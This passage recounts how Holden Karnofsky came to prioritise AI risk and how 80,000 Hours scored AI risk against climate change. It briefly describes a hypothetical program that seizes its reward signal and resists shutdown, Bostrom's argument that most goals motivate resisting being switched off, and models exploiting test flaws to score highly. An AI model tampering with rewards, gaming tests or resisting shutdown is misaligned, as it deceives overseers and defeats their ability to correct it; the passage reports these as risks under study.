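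Supporters often told him the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's Mugging, as he had in his 2011 post on expected value, and pointed out that the institute's leaders rejected it too. He still called reducing the risk of global catastrophe a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it put their money in a fund and wait for better organisations.

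### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and broadly agreed with the criticism. He thought Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past incompetence, or wrong in ways the institute had never clearly explained. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he listed improvements, such as consolidating the institute's bank accounts and having three or four people check them regularly. Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over, and solved most problems by reading what experts recommended and asking people who had done the work before. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted in the same discussion that he hadn't been able to run the organisation and had known it.

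Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, but thought it would go wrong in mostly the same ways. A program that recommends plans has to model the world, search a vast number of possibilities and explain the result to a person. Someone has to specify mathematically what counts as a good plan and a good explanation, and a mistake in either could be disastrous. Users also cannot always check the advice. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, they might have to trust that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky concluded that either design would need the kind of specialist the institute wanted to train.

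He also denied that most software leaves the decision to people. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs act without human approval, because a human would slow them down or add too little. In the comments, a systems administrator described a similar pattern in his own work. He would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. Muehlhauser added that competition made tools a poor safeguard, since even if six careful teams built tools, a seventh might build an agent.

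Karnofsky wasn't persuaded. He thought donors should demand more impressive evidence of the institute's competence if its mission was as broad as these replies implied. The two sides' argument over tools and agents was about machines that nobody knew how to build.

### What changed his mind

His explanation for the experts' silence changed the most. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, but didn't necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing them.

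In January 2014 Karnofsky's team began a short investigation, which it wrote up in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That month, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded a conversation. In it, Karnofsky said he preferred to think about global catastrophic risks in general, and doubted that there was a sharp line around existential ones. By June he suspected that people were neglecting AI risk even though acting then might help.

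Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom argued that such a machine could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication. He thought it put the institute's case more clearly and carefully, but expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, several public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving machines goals that match human values. Karnofsky did not find the book's critics convincing. None of the AI researchers among them used his distinction between tools and agents, so he doubted that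 the distinction could explain their earlier lack of interest.

Karnofsky paused the investigation until after a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new charity, organised it, and Open Philanthropy planned to send representatives. An open letter followed, which he considered too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But what he heard from the conference convinced him that there were no strong counterarguments, though he had long assumed there were. He now believed that no field had real expertise on the subject, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and the staff of Yudkowsky's institute.

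This conclusion is weaker evidence for AI risk than it may seem. If no field studies a danger, the silence of experts is neither a good reason to dismiss the danger nor a reason to believe in it. A book's reception is also better evidence of what researchers had thought about than of how future machines will behave.

Progress in AI weakened Karnofsky's 2012 arguments more directly. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, was producing excellent results, but people found it very hard to see how the networks reached them. That undermined his hope that users could inspect a tool's reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, suggested that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. He had considered both outcomes possible but unlikely.

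Soon after the conference, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Karnofsky worried that the problem was no longer neglected, and that other donors had been convinced by the same evidence he had. Open Philanthropy reviewed the institute's call for research proposals closely, decided to help fund it, and then hired the researcher Daniel Dewey to survey the field. By the end, Karnofsky thought there was still plenty for a new donor to do.

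Karnofsky had also become more open to speculative projects in general. He used to think that good ideas came almost entirely from trial and error, but when his team looked at 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, he was surprised by how many had worked roughly as planned without much feedback. He was also struck by how often Jeremy Bentham, reasoning from simple principles, had taken positions that people at the time found repugnant but many now accept. Such examples are easy to choose with hindsight, and Karnofsky acknowledged that there were many stories of intellectual planning gone wrong.

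He had also come to think more highly of effective altruists. In 2012 he thought of the rationalists he knew as clever people with few accomplishments. By 2016 he thought they had spotted an important problem early, and he wanted to fund the movement's growth. He was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy, and admitted that his changing social circle had played a part, which he considered minor.

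*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), a short version of this account, appeared on the organisation's blog on 6 September. In the longer document, Karnofsky denied that he had held out from stubbornness or failed to understand the arguments, and said he had needed new evidence to change his mind. He also thought that people who still held his old views might be right.

### A one-in-ten chance within 20 years

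By then he had already set out the case for making AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed version. AI would very probably count as transformative if any of the following happened:

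- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could do, unaided and for about the same cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons became the main cause of such a transition.

The definition doesn't require machines to be conscious or to match humans at everything. A system that only did science could qualify.

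Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys. For the one he considered most useful, published in 2014, Müller and Bostrom asked researchers by what year they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that most of the researchers had answered off the cuff.

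Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They and three others listed the main abilities that AI still lacked. The list was not especially long, and the solutions to several of the problems seemed like they might overlap. Karnofsky thought that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance, might be enough.

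Recent results made this easier to believe. In a standard image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players, in four of five games.

Karnofsky admitted that the six researchers, three of them his friends, were a small and unrepresentative group, and that outsiders couldn't check the unpublished discussions. He did not expect his post to convince people outside the organisation. But he thought the estimate was quite different from the guesses behind Pascal's Mugging, because his inquiries could have produced a lower number. For example, he gave meat grown from stem cells a chance of 5% or less of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

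### Why he thought philanthropy could help

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged the problem by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought the largest dangers were misuse, for instance by terrorists or authoritarian governments, and accidents with systems that pursued the wrong goal. He described a program that learns to maximise a reward signal, which in a video game it can do only by playing well. A more capable program with access to the real world might take control of the signal itself, set it to the maximum, and try to avoid being shut down. Its makers might see nothing wrong in testing, because the program would behave this way only once it was capable enough. He thought a race between institutions to deploy such systems would make accidents more likely.

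Given a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, if such AI led to human extinction one time in ten, the chance of extinction from AI in that period would be 1%, or 70 million deaths in expectation out of 7 billion people. A donor who cut that risk by a thousandth would save 70,000 lives in expectation, without counting any future generations. The one in ten is an illustration, not Karnofsky's figure. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. But with numbers like these, someone could rank AI risk near the top of their priorities without accepting Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

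On neglectedness, Karnofsky found only a few organisations focused on the risks, most of them linked to effective altruism. Musk was now concentrating his time and significant funding on OpenAI, an AI company that started as a nonprofit in 2015, and Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on a similar scale.

His main doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and work done in 2016 might be irrelevant to the systems people eventually built. He answered that researchers could already study specific problems, such as how to stop a program from tampering with its rewards. He also thought that philanthropists were unusually well placed to support a young field steadily for decades, and that 20 years was not long to wait by that standard. Even if the early research proved useless, it would train people who could work on the problem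 later.

Karnofsky was also afraid of doing harm. Publicity about AI risk had already led to exaggerated media stories, and he feared that more of it would bring premature regulation and turn researchers against the subject. At the time he thought that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber" of effective altruists and close advisers. His team asked 35 AI researchers for their views and spoke to 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers who they thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the conversations could only partly ease his worry.

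### The first grants

Open Philanthropy gave about $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute's research programme in 2015. In August 2016 it gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Russell. That was its biggest grant in the field so far and brought its total to about $7.5 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The same year it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the renamed charity that Karnofsky had told donors to avoid. Karnofsky thought the institute had become more focused and better run since 2012.

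In March 2017, Open Philanthropy made a far larger grant, promising OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI studied safety, but its main aim was to build advanced AI. Critics could object that the money helped to speed up a race that Karnofsky himself had called dangerous. Defenders could reply that OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway, since its funders had announced commitments of $1 billion, and that the board seat gave someone who cared about safety a say in what it did.

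Both the objection and the reply depend on what would have happened without the grant. The $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion pledged, but it mattered more if the other funders were slow to deliver. The value of the board seat is even harder to estimate, because it depends on which decisions OpenAI would have made differently without Karnofsky on the board.

### How the arguments look in 2026

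Karnofsky's 20-year forecast runs until May 2036, so as of October 2026 it is just past halfway. AI systems have not clearly met any of his three conditions. They still do science mainly with people, and they have not taken over the tasks that made up most jobs in 2016. Even if this is still true in 2036, that alone will not show that a forecast of at least 10% was wrong. The survey's median date of 2024 has already passed, but it was the date by which researchers gave only a 10% chance.

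The reasoning behind the forecast has held up better than many people would have expected in 2016. Karnofsky thought deep learning had no clear limits, and developers have since used it to build single systems that can write essays, solve mathematical problems and program computers. Staff at the funder now talk about a much shorter period than 20 years. Coefficient Giving has published a letter to friends and family in which George Rosenfeld, its deputy director for global catastrophic risks, explains why AI could transform the world "in the coming years" and why he is worried about its current course.

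Both sides of the debate over tools and agents were partly right. The first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had imagined, though they were far more general than a mapping program. Companies then let the same kind of model browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks without asking permission at every step, a progression the systems administrator had described quite accurately in 2012. Tools turned out to be easy to convert into agents, and customers wanted agents. Developers have also seen models exploit flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task, a milder version of the reward problem Karnofsky described in 2016.

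His other objections of 2012 have proved right in some respects. Companies release one version after another and correct some of the faults they find, which is closer to the trial and error he recommended than to launching an all-powerful AGI on the strength of a mathematical proof. They also use human judgements of what is helpful to train their models, so making a model useful and making it behave well are partly the same goal, as he suggested they might be. This does not show that the method will still work for systems much more capable than their makers, the case that worried Yudkowsky.

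Karnofsky's answer to the argument about a race looks weaker. He had assumed that anyone who rushed to build agents would be too greedy or short-sighted to care about safety theory, but some of the people now competing to build them came from his own circle. Dario Amodei, one of the three friends behind the 2016 forecast, went on to lead Anthropic. Its founders said they wanted to make AI safer, and it now competes with OpenAI to build the most capable systems.

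## How 80,000 Hours scored AI risk against climate change

Karnofsky assessed the importance, neglectedness and tractability of AI risk in words rather than numbers, which made it hard to compare with a problem as different as climate change. The staff of the careers project 80,000 Hours needed such comparisons because their readers were choosing what to spend decades working on. The project's *Which cause is most effective?* (2014) rated causes 2, 3 or 4 on each factor, with a warning that the numbers "do not correspond to any scale". By 2016 the staff had a proper scale, on which AI risk scored 27 points and extreme climate change 20. On paper, this meant an extra person would be about 3,000 times as useful working on AI risk.

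### Three ratios

80,000 Hours took the three factors from Karnofsky's organisation and turned them into a formula with help from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains the aim, which is to estimate how much good one extra unit of effort does, such as a year's work or a dollar. For most problems nobody can estimate that directly. The formula therefore splits it into three ratios, which the forum essay *Against neglectedness* writes out in full:

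- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three cancels out the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose a disease destroys a million years of healthy life, donors spend $10 million on it, and doubling that sum would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $100,000 raises spending by 1% and solves about 0.01% of the problem, which saves 100 years of healthy life, or one for every $1,000. If donors were already spending $10 billion, the same $100,000 would raise spending by only 0.001% and save a tenth of a year, at a cost of $1 million per healthy year. The disease is just as bad and doubling the money would still solve 1% of the problem,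 but each extra dollar does a thousandth as much good.

The example assumes that every doubling of effort solves about the same share of a problem, whether the doubling costs $10 million or $10 billion. 80,000 Hours thought returns most likely diminish in this way, but might increase at very small scales. *Against neglectedness* argues that the organisation gave neglectedness too much weight.

80,000 Hours changed some of its definitions after it first scored climate change. Until early 2017, solvability was a qualitative score, and neglectedness also counted effort that helped with a problem by accident. The forum post *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) announced the new definitions in February. The 2016 climate scores and the 2017 AI scores therefore used different versions of the rubric, although 80,000 Hours ranked both problems on one list. The Borgen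 Project, an anti-poverty group, reported that AI ranked first among the 11 problems on that list.

### The scoring tables

Problems differ so much on these ratios that ordinary numbers are awkward. The world spent about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on ending factory farming, a difference of more than 3,000 times. 80,000 Hours used a logarithmic scale, like the one for earthquakes, on which two points mean a factor of ten and one point means a factor of about 3.2. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, a reader can add the three scores instead of multiplying the ratios. If two problems' totals differ by d points, an extra person does this many times more good on the higher one:

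10^(d/2)

The score for scale runs from 0 to 16. The rubric has several columns so that a scorer can compare a danger to humanity with a disease or a loss of income.

| Scale score | Cut in extinction risk if solved | Years of healthy life saved each year | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | Ending the risk of nuclear war and pandemics |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | Ending extreme poverty |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | Curing cancer |
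| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | Raising aid by a third and giving it out as cash |

A problem's score is the highest it gets in any column. The staff set the exchange rates between columns using their own judgement, which they admitted they had not fully explained. The rates are surprisingly modest compared with Bostrom's argument. His lowest estimate of the future was 10¹⁸ years of life, so a 1% cut in extinction risk would be worth 10¹⁶ years. In the table, the same cut is worth a billion healthy years annually, which would take ten million years to add up to as much. The exchange rates matter a great deal for comparing AI with malaria, but much less for comparing AI with extreme climate change, because AI and extreme climate change can both go in the extinction column.

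Neglectedness runs from 0 to 12 and solvability from 0 to 8.

| Neglectedness score | Annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

| Solvability score | Share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve |
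|---|---|
| 8 | 100% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.01% |

For neglectedness, the scorer uses the column with the lowest score, since most of the resources will be there. The article's example of this rule is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, which it scores as 4, although the correct score from its own table is 2. The 80,000 Hours staff were also reluctant to give very high scores, and assumed that any problem received at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search showed otherwise.

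Solvability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting what money will achieve. For research with no track record, the scorers relied mostly on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts. They scored uncertain projects by expected value.

### Twenty points against twenty-seven

In spring 2016, 80,000 Hours published a profile of the extreme risks of climate change, meaning the small chance of very large rises in temperature. It announced the profile to readers in May in *Is climate change the biggest problem in the world?* The profile gave climate change 2 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. Its scale score was almost certainly 14 out of 16, since a later critic who rewrote the profile gave scale 14 and argued for changing only the other two scores.

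In his 2017 AI profile, Robert Wiblin put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. This gave a score of 15 for scale, halfway between the scores for those two figures. Annual funding of about $10 million gave 8 for neglectedness. He thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%, which gave 4 for solvability.

| Factor | Extreme climate change | AI risk | Gap | AI ahead by a factor of |
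|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 14 | 15 | 1 | about 3 |
| Neglectedness | 2 | 8 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Solvability | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | 7 | about 3,000 |

Neglectedness accounts for six of the seven points. The remaining point is for importance, because 80,000 Hours rated AI as about three times more important to solve than climate change, not thousands of times. It rated the two problems as equally hard to make progress on.

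The score of 15 for AI may be generous, because a "serious catastrophe" need not be extinction. Fewer than 100 people worked directly on the problem, which also gives a score of 8 for staff. Wiblin counted $9 million of spending for 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, so the field's growth had already lowered its score by about a point. He left out spending on making AI more powerful, which was more than 100 times as large, because none of it was meant to reduce the risk.

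The climate figure needed more adjustment. 80,000 Hours thought the world probably spent $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year on preventing climate change, then cut this to an "effective" $10 billion to $100 billion because much of the spending would have happened anyway, wasn't aimed at the extreme risks, or went to the wrong things. This raised climate change's score for neglectedness. At $100 billion it would have scored 0, and the gap with AI would have been nine points, a factor of about 30,000. The score of 2 is also based on the bottom of the adjusted range, where climate change looks most neglected.

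One of the reasons is doubtful, because the same profile conceded that cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming by more than it reduces ordinary warming. Most of the existing money was therefore going to a sensible strategy against extreme risks, even if the people spending it had other aims. So the 2016 scorers seem to have been too generous to climate change on the factor that lowered its overall score most.

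80,000 Hours also published a rough conversion from total scores to reductions in existential risk. At 28 points, one extra person would cut the risk by 0.001%, and at 20 points by 0.0000001%. By interpolation, a person who joined the work on AI, at 27 points, would cut it by about 0.0003%. If the catastrophe killed all 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that person would save about 24,000 lives in expectation, compared with seven or eight for a person who joined the work on climate change. The organisation advised readers not to rely on these absolute figures. But the gap between the two, like the argument from Karnofsky's forecast, does not depend on counting future generations.

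### Robertson's rescoring

Martin Hare Robertson, a forum member, thought climate change deserved a higher score. In October 2019 he rewrote the 2016 profile in the same format and posted it as *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*. He raised solvability from 4 to 6 and neglectedness from 2 to 6, for a total of 26. Within two weeks he had cut neglectedness to 4, which lowered the total to 24. That left climate change three points behind AI, a factor of about 30. 80,000 Hours regarded any gap of three points or less as a close call.

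On neglectedness, Robertson argued that the rubric is unfair to problems that need a great deal of money, because the world may spend $10 billion a year on one and still fall far short. He cited a UN estimate that countries would have to increase their efforts three- to fivefold to limit warming to 1.5°C. He wanted to compare current funding with the total required, so that if one problem needs $100 and another needs $200, and each has $50, the second counts as more neglected.

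A commenter replied under the heading "More expensive things are worse", and Robertson's example supports this. Another $50 would finish the cheaper problem but cover only a third of the $150 still needed for the other. If solving either does equal good, an extra dollar achieves three times as much on the cheaper problem. The rubric already accounts for this under solvability, where a high cost counts against a problem. Under Robertson's change, a high cost would also count in the problem's favour, and the three ratios would no longer cancel to give good done per dollar.

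Robertson also objected that the rubric favours problems on which one extra person can have a large impact, and overlooks those that already have many people working on them and could use many more. This is true, and it would be a serious fault if a government were using the rubric to decide how to spend billions. But 80,000 Hours was advising individuals, so it wanted to know what one more person could do.

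Robertson gave more figures to support his solvability score. Project Drawdown, a group that studies climate solutions, had listed 80 measures that would avoid 1,034 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide between 2020 and 2050 at a cost of $29.6 trillion. That is nearly all of the 1,110 gigatonnes that would be emitted over those 30 years if emissions stayed at their 2018 level of 37 gigatonnes a year. The world was investing about $463 billion a year in climate action, or $13.9 trillion over 30 years. The extra money from doubling that investment would cover nearly half the cost of the measures. Robertson concluded that doubling the effort would solve between 10% and 100% of the problem, and chose the cautious end of that range, a score of 6.

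But the budget behind this score is $463 billion a year, while a neglectedness score of 4 stands for $1 billion. 80,000 Hours had warned scorers to measure the same effort throughout. If both scores use the full $463 billion, solvability is about 7.3 and neglectedness is about −1.3, which is below the bottom of the table, for a sum of 6. If both use the "effective" $10 billion of the 2016 profile, neglectedness is 2. Doubling that budget adds $300 billion over 30 years, which is 1% of $29.6 trillion, so solvability is 4 and the sum is again 6. Either way, Robertson's cost estimates give the original total of 20.

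This calculation treats a dollar for solar panels and a dollar for lobbying as equivalent, which they may not be. Someone who persuades a government to tax carbon, or finds a way to make batteries much cheaper, could prevent far more emissions than solar panels bought with their salary. That is probably the best argument for a higher score, but Robertson would have needed evidence about campaigns and research to make it, and the Drawdown costs don't provide that.

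Other commenters compared his total with the scores of other problems. Global health had 21 points on the organisation's list, so climate change would have been about 300 times as good a use of resources if it scored 26, and about 30 times as good if it scored 24. One commenter found this hard to reconcile with a recent forum analysis in which global development work generally did better than climate work. Another suggested scoring ordinary and extreme warming separately, because they call for different responses. Drought-resistant crops could help a great deal with the warming that scientists expect but very little in the worst cases. Trying to reverse warming artificially might be worth the danger only as a last resort.

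An 80,000 Hours staff member, who had seven podcast interviews to record that month, replied that he couldn't respond in detail but that reasonable people could disagree. The organisation substantially updated its climate profile in May 2020.

### How much depends on the extinction risk

Robertson and 80,000 Hours agreed on a scale score of 14, which in the extinction column means that solving climate change would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Many people who have studied the question would call that much too high. Each tenfold reduction in that estimate lowers the scale score by two points. The table keeps neglectedness at 2, solvability at 4 and AI at 27.

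| Extinction risk from climate change | Scale | Total | Gap with AI | AI ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 5 | about 300 |
| 1% | 14 | 20 | 7 | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 18 | 9 | about 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 16 | 11 | about 300,000 |

Nobody can measure these risks, and reasonable people might choose any of the lower three rows, so the factor of 3,000 means little as a number. The ranking of the two problems is much more stable. Even a 10% chance of extinction from climate change, the highest the table allows, leaves AI five points ahead.

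The figures in the bottom rows also probably score climate change too low, because extinction is only one of the scoring columns. If stopping climate change would save 100 million years of healthy life each year, it would score 12 for that alone, however small the chance of extinction. The 2016 profile covered only the extreme risks, which left out such harms, and Robertson complained that it gave no reason for this.

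AI's scale score rests on even less evidence. In 2017 the risk range of 1% to 10% came from interviews and reading, and AI researchers disagreed about whether there was any danger. If the risk were a tenth of what Wiblin thought, AI would score 25. The comparison with climate change would be close if the chance of an AI catastrophe were roughly one in 3,000, and the two problems would tie at 20 points if it were about one in 100,000. A reader who thinks superintelligent machines are close to impossible can therefore use the same rubric and put climate change first.

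### The organisation's own doubts

Some of 80,000 Hours' scores implied that working on one problem was 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but it thought the real differences were smaller. A very high score might contain an unnoticed mistake. Work that seems unimportant may also turn out to be useful in unexpected ways, which limits how far one problem can outrank another. The staff advised taking the totals with "a lot of salt", and were reasonably confident in a ranking only if the gap was at least four points. AI's lead over climate change met that threshold, as did its six-point lead over global health.

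People outside the organisation were less forgiving. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff thought that ranking AI above global health reinforced the charge that effective altruists rely too much on what they can quantify, since it put a hypothetical disaster ahead of existing suffering that people know how to prevent. This criticism fits the AI profile well, because its most important inputs were guesses written as numbers. Putting them in a table did at least let critics like Robertson find the guesses they disagreed with.

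The totals also depend on how one defines a problem. Malaria scores better than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it, and health in Kenya scores better than health in Costa Rica. 80,000 Hours warned that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing just by redrawing its boundaries. This affects the comparison because AI safety was a small field with a narrow purpose, while the spending counted for climate change included most of the world's wind farms. Someone could instead assess a small field within climate change, such as research on the effects of more than 4°C of warming, and find that it has very little money. It would score much better for neglectedness than climate change as a whole, but lower for scale, since solving it would remove only part of the danger.

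80,000 Hours also added up to four points for personal fit, giving 4 to someone who could become a world leader in a field and 0 to someone with no motivation or relevant skills. For a brilliant climate scientist who would be hopeless at AI research, climate change rises to 24 and AI stays at 27, which turns a clear ranking into a close call. The organisation believed that the best people in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median, so a reader who followed the ranking into a field that did not suit their abilities could do much less good than they hoped. Fit matters less for people who earn to give, because the charity receives their money and not their skills.

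### A ranking without scores

80,000 Hours still ranks problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability but no longer publishes scores. In reply to the forum question *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, its website director said that the calculations had not really been driving the staff's views and gave "a misleading sense of precision". She now decides the order herself, without a vote, after surveying colleagues and outside advisers and discussing it with them. She starts from the previous list, so the old scores may still have some influence, since they helped shape earlier lists. When a commenter proposed a new scoring system built on the factors that do drive the staff's views, she was unsure it was worth the effort and expected it to have the same problem.

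Profiles now describe the factors mostly in words. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* puts current spending at over $640 billion a year and calls the problem more tractable than many other global catastrophic risks, because everyone can measure emissions and there is plenty of experience of what works. In 2016, climate change had the same solvability score as AI. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* gives a broader figure of about $1.6 trillion for all climate finance, of which $6 billion to $10 billion is philanthropic.

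Under the old rubric, AI would still score higher than climate change on neglectedness, by four to six points compared with six in 2017. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which would score 6. The organisation's current list gives a figure of fewer than 10,000 people working on all the risks from AI, which would score at least 4. Climate spending, with the same tenfold discount as in 2016, now comes to between $64 billion and $160 billion, which would score about 0.

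Climate change's place in the ranking has changed more than AI's. Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January, with power-seeking AI systems first and climate change ninth and last, behind factory farming and global health. 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that the exact order is wrong in some ways. In April 2025 it decided to focus on helping people prepare for AGI, and it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI. It warns that its views on those problems, including climate change, are likely to go out of date.

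## The dispute over how far climate change threatens human survival

In 2016, 80,000 Hours gave climate change a score implying that solving the problem would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. In October 2024, its *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* put the chance of climate change directly causing extinction at less than one in a million, at least 10,000 times lower. The estimate fell partly because the news about emissions had improved, and partly because members of the movement had looked much harder for ways warming could kill everyone and found none. Their critics mostly accepted this but thought the main danger was indirect, because a hotter world could make wars and other disasters more likely.

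### GiveWell looks at the worst cases

GiveWell's first investigation of the subject, now listed as Open Philanthropy's *Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2013), relied on the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. The staff concluded that unchecked warming would do enormous harm through hunger, floods, disease and lost income. They also noted that people's welfare in the IPCC's scenarios depended more on economic growth and adaptation than on the amount of warming. Effective altruists who gave climate change a low priority often repeated this point over the next decade.

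Work on climate change was already well funded. Each year, American philanthropists gave a few hundred million dollars, and the federal government spent about $8 billion, most of it on technology.

What kept the staff interested was the chance that the forecasts were too mild. Under high emissions the IPCC considered warming of 2.4 to 6.4°C by 2100 "likely", which Open Philanthropy took to leave a chance of around 10% of more than 6.4°C. Harm also rises faster than temperature. If it rises with the square of the warming, a common assumption, then a 10% chance of 6.4°C does about as much expected harm as a certain 2°C:

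0.1 × 6.4² ≈ 4.1, compared with 1 × 2² = 4

The staff doubted that the square was exactly right and thought the true curve might be steeper. If harm rose with the cube of warming, the 10% chance would be more than three times as bad as the certain 2°C, so a donor who looked only at the central forecast could miss most of the expected harm. Great expected harm does not necessarily mean a risk of extinction, however. The staff's examples included five metres of sea level rise, which the climate scientist James Hansen thought possible this century, and conflict over scarce resources, but neither would obviously end humanity.

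The same interest in worst cases led them to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. *Geoengineering Research* (Karnofsky, 2013) concentrated on ways to cool the planet artificially, which might halt warming quickly in an emergency. Karnofsky's team found only about $11 million a year in funding for such research worldwide. But the research might do harm by tempting governments to use a dangerous technology or do less to cut emissions, and some experts the team consulted had mixed feelings about a new funder. Karnofsky paused the investigation because going further would probably have required a full-time specialist.

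In September 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $2 million to a group that works on how to govern this research. Four years later the group, by then renamed, received another $7 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Degrees Initiative*. Open Philanthropy had promised OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, more than three times the two grants combined.

### Cool Earth and its replacements

MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* (2015) brought the discussion of climate change to a much wider audience. He reported that most economists expected 2 to 4°C of warming to cost about 2% of world income, roughly a year's growth. At $32 of damage per tonne of carbon dioxide, the average American's 21 tonnes a year did about $670 of damage. He then repeated GiveWell's argument about worst cases, criticising these figures for leaving out the less likely outcomes. He wrote that the IPCC put the chance of warming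 above 6°C at more than 5%, and that if such warming might bring down civilisation, the true cost of a tonne could be far higher than $32.

MacAskill recommended that readers who wanted to act give to Cool Earth, a charity that supports the livelihoods of people in the rainforest so that they have less need to let loggers in. Giving What We Can's best guess was that the charity prevented a tonne of emissions for $1.34. MacAskill raised this to $5 to allow for error. At that price, an American could offset a year's emissions for about $105. Cool Earth wrote in *Doing Good Better*, a notice on its website, that it was "very proud to be included".

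The research behind the recommendation was thin. According to a comment under *Why we have over rated Cool Earth*, two interns with no background in the subject had written Giving What We Can's climate reports, probably in about two months. Sanjay, the forum member who wrote the post, objected that loggers who can't cut down one community's trees may move on to the next community's, and that nobody knew what would happen after the charity left. He concluded that the work had a fairly low impact in some countries and that there was too little evidence to judge it in others. Cool Earth disagreed with parts of his analysis.

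Commenters disagreed about how seriously people had taken the recommendation. Some said everyone knew it was tentative, while others remembered it as the movement's standard answer to anyone who asked about climate change. One thought nobody had checked the numbers because climate charities generally could not compete with the movement's other recommendations. If so, the low ranking partly sustained itself, because members did little research on a cause they had already ruled out and so were unlikely to find reasons to rank it higher.

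More serious research came in 2018 from Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies. Some members wanted to give to climate work however it ranked against other causes. John Halstead's report for them recommended two organisations that try to change policy. The Coalition for Rainforest Nations had campaigned for countries to measure deforestation nationally, so that a country gains nothing when loggers move from one of its forests to another. The Clean Air Task Force, an American group, lobbies for regulation and for neglected technologies such as carbon capture.

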